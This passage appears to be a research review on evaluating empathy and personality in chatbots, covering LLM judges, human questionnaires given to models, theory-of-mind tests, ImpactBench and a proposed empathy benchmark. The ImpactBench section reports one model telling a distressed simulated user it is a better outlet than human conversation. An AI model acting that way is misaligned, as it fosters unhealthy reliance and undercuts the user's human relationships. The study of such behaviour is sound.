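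Some judges seem to respond to surface features. *SPLIT* (2026), which tested replies in English and Ukrainian, found only weak agreement between judges and people on empathy, and the judges were too lenient. Contreras found that judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at .87 with reply length, compared with .44 for human raters. Following length that closely is arguably correct when rating verbosity, but it would be a serious fault when rating warmth. Judges' ratings can also match models' self-reports when human ratings don't, so agreement between judges and self-reports isn't independent confirmation.

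Kumar and colleagues' overall median does not show how poorly the models did on one component, dismissing emotions. The experts agreed with one another at .49, but none of the three models agreed with them above .17 with either of two prompting methods. A benchmark that relied on these models as judges could miss the replies most likely to hurt someone. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a team would have to check this for each component separately.

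The check should use replies from the models that the benchmark ranks, because their uniformly polished text may be harder to tell apart than human replies. It should also include ratings from recipients wherever the benchmark makes claims about how users feel. Model judges can then do much of the routine rating of questions and advice, while people concentrate on dismissals and misread feelings. But Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and others that no statistical correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it rates.

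## Giving human questionnaires to language models

A self-report questionnaire needs no raters, because the respondent supplies the score. Psychologists have spent decades writing such questionnaires, checking their factors and collecting answers from large numbers of people, so researchers have many multi-item scales to try on language models. A researcher can put each statement into a prompt, ask for a number from 1 to 5 and add up the answers. Many studies do this with the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Some also use the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, Davis's empathy questionnaire. But psychologists validated these scales on people, and a scale that works in one population can fail in another.

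### Measurement invariance

An instrument has measurement invariance if two respondents with the same level of a trait are equally likely to give each answer, whichever population they come from. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, write the answer to item $i$ as

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i.$$

This is the earlier factor model, with trait $\xi$, loading $\lambda_i$ and noise $\varepsilon_i$, plus an intercept $\alpha_i$. The intercept, which has nothing to do with Cronbach's alpha, is the expected answer when the trait is zero. Psychologists usually check three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

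| Level | What must match in both populations | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Using the same components for both |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Comparing how the trait relates to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Comparing average scores |

Suppose that people's average answer to "Other people's misfortunes upset me" is $2 + 0.7\xi$, where the trait $\xi$ runs from 0 to 4. People in the middle of that range would answer 3.4 on average. A chatbot trained to deny having feelings might have an intercept of 1 instead of 2, so at the same level of the trait it would average 2.4. A researcher comparing the two averages would wrongly conclude that the chatbot was less empathic. A low loading would shrink the differences between chatbots' answers. With a loading of 0.1, chatbots at opposite ends of the trait would differ by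 only 0.4 points, compared with 2.8 for people.

Similar averages aren't evidence of invariance either. Sühr and colleagues point out that human averages on one Big Five questionnaire range from 2.89 to 3.66. On a scale with equal numbers of normal and reverse-worded items, a model that answers 5 to everything would score 3, which is within that range and could be mistaken for an ordinary person's score.

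### The favourable case

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that human questionnaires can work with language models. The researchers gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, and 11 tests of related attributes such as aggression and creativity. The figures here come from the 2023 preprint. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

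The researchers needed many respondents to test validity, so they simulated them with prompts. They combined 50 short biographies, five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. One biography describes someone who works in an animal shelter and has never met their father. The table shows how strongly the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait correlated, and how far this exceeded the correlations between different traits. The researchers wanted a gap of at least .40.

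| Model | Same trait, two questionnaires | Gap to different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, before instruction tuning | .00 | −.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | .59 | .15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .82 | .39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .28 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .51 |

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made the biggest difference. Among tuned models, larger ones generally did better. In the better models, scores correlated with the other tests much as they do in people. For example, more agreeable respondents reported less aggression. When the researchers prompted models to adopt particular personalities, the models' social media posts changed to match.

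A habit of agreeing with everything is unlikely to explain these results, because it would tend to raise the correlations between different traits too. But the respondents were prompts, so a correlation of .90 means that a prompt that raised GPT-4o's extraversion score on one questionnaire also raised it on the other. This shows that the model interprets the two questionnaires consistently, but not whether GPT-4o without a biography is more extraverted than another model.

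In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) had 14 Llama and Qwen models predict 272 Taiwanese students' answers to six questionnaires from their answers to a seventh. The seven questionnaires included the Interpersonal Reactivity Index. Larger models reproduced the pattern of correlations between the scales better, but exaggerated it. For the largest tuned Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, the slope relating the model's correlations to the students' was 1.53, where 1 would mean no exaggeration. Unreliability in the students' answers explained only part of the exaggeration.

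A model can therefore produce a convincing factor structure for empathy because it has learned how people's answers relate to each other. Hsu and colleagues also looked for this structure inside the models. In the largest tuned Qwen model, the similarities between internal directions for the 16 subscales matched the human correlations fairly well (.66). The match was only .13 in the untuned version, although that version also predicted answers well. Even a clear internal structure would be knowledge about people's traits, which a model could have without having the traits itself.

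### Agreeing with opposite statements

Without a persona, models often give contradictory answers. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that they frequently agreed with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". This tendency to agree regardless of an item's content is called agreement bias. Researchers can separate it from the trait by comparing answers to forward items with answers to reverse items, for which agreement indicates a low level of the trait.

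Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, did this with 56 models. Let $F$ be a respondent's average answer to the forward items, $R$ the average answer to the reverse items before any rescoring, and $m$ the midpoint of the scale. Their estimates of the trait and the bias are

$$\hat{\theta} = m + \frac{F - R}{2}, \qquad \hat{b} = \frac{F + R}{2} - m.$$

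Someone who answers 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool" scores 4 for neuroticism and 0 for bias. A model that answers 4 to both scores 3 for neuroticism, the midpoint, and 1 for bias.

The same reasoning gives a test for a whole group. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who score high on forward items should score low on reverse items, so the two averages should correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in how readily they agree, the correlation should be positive. Meyer and colleagues compared the models with 20,993 people who had answered the same 300 items:

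| Trait | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.73 | +.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | +.64 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | +.81 |
| Agreeableness | −.69 | +.61 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | +.68 |

If $\rho$ is this correlation, the bias accounts for a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the combined variance in trait and bias, which is 81–90% for the models and 9–16% for people. Five models gave the same answer to every item, but leaving them out did not change the sign of any correlation. Models sometimes misread negations, but restricting the reverse items to those without one did not change any sign either. Some models leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones, so sycophancy is an unlikely explanation for the bias.

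This kind of bias can make a bad questionnaire look reliable. If all the items are worded in the same direction, models that tend to agree score high on every item and models that tend to disagree score low, so the items correlate. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 scales and tasks covering personality and attitudes to risk. In the models, the balance between regular and reverse-worded items almost perfectly predicted how weakly the items correlated with one another (−.95, compared with −.41 in people). The models' alphas were .85 to .96 on scales with few or no reverse-worded items, but the correlations between items fell to about zero on balanced scales. A high alpha across models for the Perth Empathy Scale, which has no reverse-worded items, would therefore be very weak evidence that it measures empathy in them.

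Behavioural tasks have the same weakness. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that tends to pick B appears risk-seeking. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half the items as an easy remedy, but they haven't tested it.

The conclusion is less certain for the most capable models. Of the 56 models, 46 were open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had about half the average bias of the open ones (0.23 against 0.48). They matched the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness but had roughly twice that person's bias on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with people's average bias, which was only 0.09, but opposite biases cancel out when averaged over thousands of people. Ten models are too few to establish how much of the variation among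 leading chatbots is bias.

### Flattering answers, wording and language

Balancing the items doesn't remove social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. A respondent with this bias denies worrying and claims to stay calm, just as a calm person would, so the bias looks like calmness in the scores. Empathy questionnaires have the same problem, since nearly everyone considers empathy desirable.

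Contreras reviews earlier evidence on this and other distortions. In a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues, models' answers moved towards the desirable end of the scale by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they answered more items in a row, and the effect was stronger in more capable models. The accumulating items apparently revealed that the questionnaire was a personality test. Asking each question in a new conversation should reduce that cue. Gupta and colleagues found that changing the order of the options, the direction of the scale or the phrasing of the prompt could nearly reverse a model's profile. Xie and colleagues found that scores differed by 5–20% between translations of the same item, and that refusal rates were near 30% on standard human scales.

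Still, the answers aren't random, since repeated runs of one model resemble one another. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* reports that a model is harder to recognise from its answers in another language. The study recommends treating language as an experimental condition and reporting uncertainty separately for each language. A stable profile can also come from response bias, which Meyer and colleagues found to be fairly consistent for each model within a questionnaire. This bias could therefore help identify a model without measuring any trait.

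### How much models differ, and in what

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, tested Big Five questionnaires on a much larger sample of models. They first assessed the content of five questionnaires. The original items, written for people, did not have sufficient content validity for models, but adapted items could reach it. An item such as "I like to go to parties" needs adapting because models don't go to parties. They then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families.

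Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. Models could still differ consistently, because this share also depends on how much scores vary for other reasons. But such a small share is hard to reconcile with the usual claim that one model is markedly more agreeable than another. It also helps explain Meyer and colleagues' result, because if models' traits hardly differ, most of the difference in their scores will come from bias.

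The five-factor structure also disappeared. Four of the five traits correlated at .92 or more, making them practically one factor, so the questionnaire fails even configural invariance. Comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning suggested that training shifts scores towards desirable traits. If this shift is stronger in some models than in others, scores on several desirable traits would rise and fall together, which may be why the traits merged.

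In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) found a still broader pattern across 45 questionnaires given to 50 models. They summarised each questionnaire as one score, weighting its items to capture the main way models differed on it. A single component explained 47.1% of the variance in the 45 scores. The empathy questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, had one of the strongest correlations with this component (.946, ignoring sign). Questionnaires on mindfulness and on difficulty regulating emotions correlated with it almost as strongly.

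To interpret the component, three psychology interns rated 289 of the items for six properties. Models at one end of the component tended to endorse statements about inner life, such as feelings and bodily sensations, and to reject socially desirable statements. Both relationships held after adjusting for the other properties, and desirability had the larger coefficient (−.41, compared with .23 for inner life). Agreement bias may also contribute to the component but can't fully explain it, because items about impulsivity and loneliness correlated with the component in the opposite direction from items about emotional overwhelm.

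The six properties together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the component. The .946 also comes from the researchers' own weighting, and the standard scoring of the empathy questionnaire might give a lower figure. Even so, a model's answers to "empathy" items seem to depend heavily on whether it has learned to describe itself as having experiences. Two models from the same company can differ greatly in this. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 on the component and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, but these scores don't show that the models differ as much in how they treat a grieving user.

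### A questionnaire written for chatbots

Human questionnaires may fail because they ask about things that don't apply to chatbots, such as parties and heartbeats. Contreras tested this explanation with 300 items about chatbot behaviour, which use phrases such as "I tend to" instead of "I feel". If a model's answers to these items still didn't match its behaviour, the use of human traits could not explain the mismatch.

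The five factors were responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests, four for each factor, and collected five replies to each from all 25 models, or 2,500 in total. One request asked for restaurant recommendations, which a model could answer with strong opinions or with none. Three language models judged all the replies, though none judged models from its own developer. In addition, 151 people gave 906 ratings to a sample of 300 replies. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models:

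| Factor | What a high score means | Self-report and people | Self-report and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgement | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | Cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | Original, confident, opinionated | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
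| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Mean | | .09 | .13 | .51 |

Although the factors had high alphas, the models' self-descriptions were almost unrelated to how people rated their replies. The mean correlation was .09, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18, so even a moderate average relationship is unlikely.

Noisy human ratings can't explain this. They were reliable enough to allow correlations as high as .55 to .78, depending on the factor, and after correction for unreliability four of the five correlations were still between −.18 and .26. Guardedness is the clearest case because people rated it most consistently and largely agreed with the judges. Claude Opus 4.6's answers put it two standard deviations below the mean for guardedness, but people rated it slightly above the mean. Llama 4 Maverick's answers put it slightly below the mean,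 but people rated it almost two standard deviations above.

Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of .40 rises to .71 after correction, but the interval for the uncorrected figure runs from −.18 to .70. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity also correlated only weakly with the number of words in the replies (.12) and more strongly with unrequested offers of further help (.35).

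For responsiveness, self-reports agreed much better with the LLM judges than with people, so a comparison with the judges alone would have made the self-reports look valid. The difference remained after adjustment for length, formatting and exclamation marks. It may arise because models have learned similar standards for how a good assistant sounds and apply them both when describing themselves and when judging others.

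But the difference between .53 and .18 is only just significant ($p = .042$), and Contreras did not correct for testing several factors. If all three measures reflected a single trait, the correlation between self-report and people should be at least the product of the other two correlations, about .31. The observed .18 is lower, but with only 25 models, the difference could be due to chance.

The 20 requests may also have given models too few chances to show a trait. The self-reports came from a survey format and the behaviour from ordinary chat, so the difference in format may explain some of the gap. That would still be a problem for a benchmark, because users meet the model in chat. None of the five factors is empathy, though responsiveness comes close in places. An empathy questionnaire written for chatbots might therefore still predict how people experience a chatbot's replies, but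 the study gives little reason to expect that.

### People are poor judges of their own empathy too

People's ratings of their own cognitive empathy poorly predict their scores on tests of it, so it would be unfair to hold models to a higher standard. Murphy and Lilienfeld's meta-analysis, *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* (2019), combined 85 studies with 14,327 participants who both rated their own cognitive empathy and took a test of it. The self-ratings explained about 1% of the variance in performance, a correlation of about .1. Self-ratings of emotional empathy predicted performance no worse, although they aren't supposed to measure the same ability.

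Combining different kinds of empathy and different tests might have hidden stronger relationships. Sunahara, Rosenfield and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Association Between Self-Reported Empathy and Behavioral Assessments of Social Cognition*, checked this in three studies with 2,376 participants. They separated perspective-taking from catching others' positive and negative emotions, and tested several abilities, from recognising expressions to inferring thoughts. They still found little association between self-reported empathy and test performance. How easily people recognised their own emotions was a better predictor of performance.

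Sunahara and colleagues discuss one explanation, which is that people describe their general tendencies from beliefs about themselves, without recalling particular occasions. For example, someone may sincerely believe that they always see the other side. A chatbot in a new conversation usually has no record of its earlier replies, so its answer has to come from training and the wording of the question.

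The 1% for people and Contreras's mean of .09 measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that models know themselves as well as people do. The human figure comes from comparing self-ratings with a test of ability, while Contreras compared self-ratings with observers' impressions of five traits, none of them empathy. The human figure means that an empathy questionnaire is a poor substitute for a test of cognitive empathy, even for the people it was written for. Using one to find out whether a model can read feelings has the same problem, plus the biases described above.

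Human self-reports can still be useful for other purposes. For example, Sunahara and colleagues cite research linking self-reported empathy to how people resolve conflicts. A researcher would have to establish any such link separately for models.

### Abandon the tests or revalidate them

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests to evaluate AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead. Their first main objection is that psychologists calibrated the tests on humans, so the factor loadings may not transfer to language models. Their second is that the trait itself may not transfer, because theories of personality describe creatures with bodies and social lives.

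Sühr and colleagues also object that in many studies, no result could have counted against the idea that models have personalities. Researchers call a model's scores human-like if they resemble human averages, and otherwise say that the model has a different personality. Sühr and colleagues would start again with traits on which models differ, and build tests for those.

The opposing view is that researchers can revalidate a human test for models. Serapio-García told St John's College, Cambridge, that his team's method offers a way to validate an evaluation and test how well it predicts real behaviour. Sühr and colleagues also accept human tests if someone re-establishes the trait and the measurement model for language models. The two sides disagree about what to do in the meantime and how likely revalidation is to succeed.

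So far, human questionnaires have a poor record when models answer as themselves, and not only in studies of personality. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, by Jung, Lutz and colleagues, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The tests were moderately reliable, but by Sühr and colleagues' account, the models' rankings on them did not predict their behaviour in related tasks. Researchers found these failures by applying the methods psychologists use to check human tests, which is a reason to revalidate the questionnaires for models rather than abandon them.

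Contreras's results count against revalidating human questionnaires, but they also show that new traits and items designed for AI aren't enough. Sühr and colleagues do ask for more than new items, including evidence that a test predicts behaviour. A benchmark team that writes new items without collecting that evidence could end up with a reliable questionnaire that doesn't predict how chatbots behave.

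The case for using human questionnaires is much stronger when the aim is to simulate people, because researchers can compare the simulated answers with real ones, as Hsu and colleagues did, and correct for exaggeration. Questionnaires also suit research on how models describe themselves, such as whether a new version claims more feelings than the last. For measuring a chatbot's own empathy, Sühr and colleagues have the better argument at present, because none of these studies shows that an empathy questionnaire ranks models the way the people who receive their replies would.

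Their objection also applies to tests with right answers, such as stories that test theory of mind by asking what a character believes. A flattering self-description can't raise the score on these tests, but a model may have seen the story or a close variant in its training data, while a child who passes has probably not read the test beforehand. The same score can therefore reflect different processes in children and models.

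Revalidation also has no obvious end point. Psychologists can define a population such as English-speaking adults and sample from it, but researchers haven't agreed on how to define the population of language models. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them built on a few common ancestors. A team that revalidates an empathy scale on this year's models would have to recheck it when developers change how they train chatbots to talk about themselves.

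## What claim a score can support

A team with precise components, good items and reliable raters still has to decide what it can conclude about a model from its scores. Psychologists disagree about what it takes for a test to measure empathy, and each of the three main answers requires different evidence. Freiesleben (2026) compares the three answers for language models in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*.

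### Three accounts of validity

The causal account, which Denny Borsboom and colleagues set out in 2004, is the strictest. On this view, a test measures empathy only if empathy exists in those who take it and differences in empathy cause the differences in scores. The inferential account, developed by Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane, requires evidence for each step from the answers to the conclusion people draw from them, so a score could support ranking chatbots but not approving one for a crisis line.

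In Cronbach and Meehl's nomological account, a construct gets its meaning from a network of lawlike relations with other constructs and with observable behaviour, and a test measures the construct if its scores show the relations that the network predicts.

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account. He thinks the causal account requires too much, because it's unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess theory of mind as an internal attribute, beyond behaving as if it did. Researchers who study models' internals have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as a particular city or addition. The inferential account avoids this problem but does little to define the construct. Kane himself accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network.

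Freiesleben proposes specifying the network, building benchmarks for narrow tasks, checking whether models' scores correlate as predicted, and then resolving any conflicts. His example is reasoning, which should correlate positively with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. Scores on the original EQ-Bench are closely linked to academic knowledge, which suggests that the second prediction could easily fail for language models.

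When a prediction fails, either the benchmark or the nomological network could be wrong. Freiesleben would often suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is immature. This is reasonable, but a team that always blames the benchmark will never discover errors in its network. Here the network may well be wrong, since reading feelings depends partly on reasoning.

He also argues that rich networks are easier to test on models than on people, because researchers can give the same model many more tasks. But adding benchmarks doesn't make a correlation across 25 models any more precise, because the number of models stays the same.

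### The case for the rival accounts

Borsboom's main objection to the nomological account is that correlations, however large, aren't enough to establish validity, because different causes can produce the same correlations. For example, models' tendency to agree with items made unbalanced questionnaires look reliable.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, give an example based on the mirror test, which a child or animal passes by touching a red dot on its own forehead after seeing it in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and the robot would pass without recognising itself. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish between matching people's answers and matching the computations that produce them. The computation also matters for predicting behaviour, because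 this robot would touch its own forehead after seeing a dot on somebody else's.

A good network could include that second case as a prediction, and the robot would fail it. So experiments that change one thing at a time can answer part of the causal objection even if nobody can find empathy inside the model, though they can't rule out every alternative cause.

The inferential account is most convincing when someone has to act on a score. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know whether the scores predict what will happen to its own patients, and a well-supported theory of empathy won't establish that. Freiesleben accepts that the nomological account will need ideas from the inferential one if attention shifts to the legal and ethical consequences of scores. That shift is arguably already due for empathy, since many people use chatbots for emotional support. A benchmark team can use a nomological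 network to define empathy and Kane's chain of inferences to justify a particular use of the scores.

### A small network for empathy

Imagine a diagram with "user feels understood" at the top and lines running down to two components, understanding (working out what the user feels and why) and concern (responding warmly in a way that suits the trouble). Understanding also has a line to general ability. Off to one side is unwarranted endorsement, with no line to concern. The diagram makes predictions that could fail:

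- Among models of similar general ability, those with higher scores for understanding and concern leave more users feeling understood.
- Understanding rises with general ability, and concern rises much less.
- Concern is almost unrelated to unwarranted endorsement, as Soothe and Endorse were in Chi and colleagues' study.
- If researchers swap a model's reply for one that it wrote to a different user, the score for understanding falls sharply and the score for concern falls only a little.

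The prediction that concern and endorsement are largely uncorrelated is as important as the others, because if every prediction were a positive correlation, model size alone could make them all come true. A strong correlation between concern and endorsement would suggest that raters were rewarding agreement. If the swap barely changed the score for understanding, raters were probably scoring tone rather than understanding.

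### Writing the theory down

Few benchmarks for social abilities include a diagram like this. In *Theory Trace Card*, Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026) call the missing specification a theory gap. Some benchmarks rely on an everyday word, while others cite a theory without saying which parts the task tests. As a result, readers take a score for one part of an ability as evidence about all of it, which the paper calls a validity illusion.

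The paper's opening example is Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorder Association withdrew in 2023 after it gave vulnerable users weight-loss advice. The paper doesn't cite a benchmark on which Tessa had done well, so the example illustrates the stakes more than it illustrates a validity illusion.

Their remedy is a short document, the Theory Trace Card, to accompany each evaluation. It has four fields, which they fill in for an invented empathy test:

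| Field | What it records | The empathy example |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | The framework and its components | Sharing feelings, telling self from other, perspective-taking, regulating emotion |
| Components exercised | The components that the task tests | Perspective-taking |
| Task operationalisation | The task, its format and the scoring | Choose an emotion from a fixed list after reading about someone's situation; scored by agreement with a preset label |
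| Inference and limitations | What the score supports, and its limits | Evidence of perspective-taking; no evidence about the other three components or about other cultures |

A company whose chatbot scores high on this test couldn't use the card to support a claim that the chatbot is empathic. Even the narrower claim may be too broad, because picking "sad" from a list is emotion recognition, as in EmpatheticDialogues. The card shows the assumption, so critics can challenge it, but doesn't test it.

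Another weakness of cards that outsiders write for existing benchmarks is that they can supply a theory the original team never used. In their card for EmpatheticDialogues, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues choose the appraisal theory of empathy as the closest match. They list compassion among the components exercised, but conclude only that performance supports claims about cognitive empathy. A team that fills in the card before writing its items has to settle such inconsistencies early. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues accept that people may complete a card differently, and they don't test whether readers who see one draw more cautious conclusions.

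### What a false-belief question leaves out

Theory-of-mind tests have the same gap between task and trait. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 58 papers, finds that most of the work uses false-belief questions. In one common type, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what that person thinks is inside.

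Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, built an unusually strict false-belief test with 40 tasks. Each task had a false-belief story, three control stories in which the belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model solved a task only if it answered all 16 prompts across these eight stories correctly. By this standard GPT-4 passed three quarters of the tasks, about as many as children of six do.

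The controls make lucky guesses unlikely, but they don't widen what the test covers. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues' card for the test lists only belief tracking, which is part of cognitive theory of mind. It omits affective theory of mind, which is the understanding of other people's emotions and social motives, and the use of that understanding to decide what to do.

For example, suppose the woman's brother doesn't know that their father has moved into a care home. A false-belief question would ask where the brother will go to visit him. A model can answer "the old house" by tracking who knows what. That answer doesn't show whether the model would infer that the brother might be hurt that nobody told him, or suggest that the woman call him before he sets off.

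Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested models on nested thoughts of the form "I think that you believe that she knows". GPT-4 did better than adults on questions with six levels, but answering even these harder questions is different from acting on the answers.

### A critique and a reply

In an early criticism, Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that GPT-3.5 could pass a standard false-belief task but fail after a simple change to the story removed the false belief. Kosinski replied that claims about models need statistical evidence, not anecdotes. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) has since found that models trained to reason cope better with such changes.

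Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting to that behavior. Psychologists can often assume that a person who makes a prediction will also use it, but Riemer and colleagues argue that this assumption isn't safe for language models.

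In one experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so a player who knew the opponent's move could average 1 point per round. Llama-2 70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had acted on those predictions, its average would have been only 0.05 points below perfect play, but it was actually 0.97 below. Choosing moves at random would put it 1 point below. Mixtral predicted almost equally well and averaged 0.54 points below perfect play.

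These models are old, and a newer experiment gives a partial answer. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested functional theory of mind with a word game. Two players, each with a profession, see the same four words and must choose the same one without communicating. In an invented example, a nurse and a chef see "syringe", "oven", "gloves" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, "gloves" is the sensible choice, because both jobs use them. If only the nurse knows, the nurse should choose "oven", because the chef can't know that "syringe" or "gloves" would mean anything to the other player. If neither knows, "time" is the only neutral word.

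Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice in nearly every game in the first two conditions. In the third, it struggled unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. Most of the 14 models succeeded in only 20–30% of games when one player knew more than the other, often because the better-informed player did not account for what the other didn't know.

The result counters the suggestion that language models can't use what they infer about others, at least for one strong model and a simple game. It also supports Riemer and colleagues' call for separate functional tests, since most of the models failed. There were only ten scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, so the words may have suited its associations. The game covers only beliefs and knowledge, so a perfect score would not be evidence that a model understands hurt feelings.

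### Scoring behaviours without naming a trait

A team can avoid many of these disputes by claiming less. It could report how often a chatbot gives unrequested advice or checks a guess about the user's feelings, without mentioning empathy. The largest recent example of this approach is ImpactBench, which Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues built from 26 benchmarks and describe in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026). It has 809 metrics, each pairing a behaviour with a judgement about whether it is desirable. Models pass the 460 positive metrics by showing the behaviour and the 349 negative ones by avoiding it.

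For each metric, the researchers created three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. A simulated user talked to ten models for up to six turns, producing 48,540 conversations. The user was told to provoke failure, so the results don't show how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use. GPT-5.6 Luna judged all the conversations, including its own. Models passed 68.7% of the positive tests and 53.1% of the negative ones.

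Naming specific behaviours can make a model's failure easy to describe. In one conversation, a simulated user felt unheard by a sister who had given unwanted advice. Gemini 3.7 Flash validated the user's exhaustion and at first distinguished its replies from human understanding. Under pressure, it called itself a better outlet than "a flawed human conversation". A metric for claims to understand the user better than other people do is designed to catch this kind of reply.

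Some behaviours still need interpretation. MIT Media Lab describes the behaviours as ranging from narrow ones, such as sexually explicit replies, to broader ones, such as inviting intimacy. Models avoided soliciting further engagement in only 1.7% of conversations. A judge could read "How did it feel to drive past the house?" as soliciting further engagement and count it as a fault, although EPITOME would credit it as an exploration.

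External experts assessed 33 times whether sample conversations properly tested the intended metric. They said yes in 20 cases, no in three and were unsure in ten. On one benchmark, about intruding on users' planning, every model failed every negative test. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit the rubric before attributing those failures to the models.

### Whether the totals bring the construct back

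ImpactBench also combines its metrics into 14 subareas, such as "Mental & Emotional Health", and three domains (psychological, physical and social). A public "AI Nutrition Label" gives each model letter grades, including one for "Overall Impact". A claim about a model's overall impact goes well beyond a list of behaviours and needs the same kinds of evidence as a claim about empathy.

These totals depend heavily on which benchmarks the researchers included. Two of the 26 benchmarks supply 183 of the 349 negative metrics, so they determine more than half of the negative total. The label gives GPT-5.6 Luna a B− for a score of 0.71 and Claude Sonnet 5 a C+ for 0.69. If every benchmark counts equally, the average of the positive and negative pass rates is 65.4% for both models, and Luna drops from second to fourth place on the negative metrics.

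The ten models' rankings on positive and negative metrics correlated at .94, which is some evidence that the totals reflect something real. But the use of a single judge could explain much of this correlation, and so could general capability, since the six proprietary models took the top six places on the positive metrics. Totals can also hide exceptions. GLM-5.2 came ninth on positive metrics overall but first on those for supporting creativity.

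The domain totals therefore bring back the construct problem. Even as indexes, their weights would need a justification, and the number of metrics in each benchmark isn't one. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that the results for individual benchmarks and metrics are proxies for effects on people, and that readers should mainly interpret those results, but the letter grades make that advice easy to ignore.

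Dropping the trait also has a drawback, because results on 809 behaviours don't by themselves show what a model will do in a situation that none of them covers. A well-tested account of empathy could help predict that, which is the best reason to attempt one.

### A specification for an empathy benchmark

The plan below is for a hypothetical benchmark whose team wants to keep the word "empathy". Its numbers are starting points that could change after a pilot.

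| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Claim | When adults describe an everyday trouble in English text, the chatbot's replies communicate accurate understanding and fitting concern. The claim doesn't cover inner feelings or fitness to provide therapy. |
| Components | Understanding and concern, as in the network above. Unrequested advice, unwarranted endorsement, politeness and length have separate scores that don't count as empathy. |
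| Situations | 60 unpublished situations involving grief, anger, embarrassment or worry, each with up to eight exchanges. In half, the user doesn't name the main feeling. In a third, a later message shows that the obvious first guess was wrong. Ten further conversations ask only for information. |
| Items | Five per component, scored from 0 to 2. Examples are "identifies a feeling the user hasn't named" for understanding and "responds to this particular trouble" for concern. Two items in each set describe faults. |
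| Raters | Users report what they felt and whether they felt understood. Three trained raters score a sample of conversations. LLM judges score the rest, but only on items where they agree with the raters as well as the raters agree with each other. |

The team would test 50 models, the number Contreras estimated was needed to confirm a correlation of .40. Each model would talk to 40 real people role-playing situations close to their own experience, for a total of 2,000 conversations. If differences between models account for 5% of the variation in how understood people feel, a model's average over 40 people has a reliability of .68. That is enough to detect a fairly strong relationship but not a weak one.

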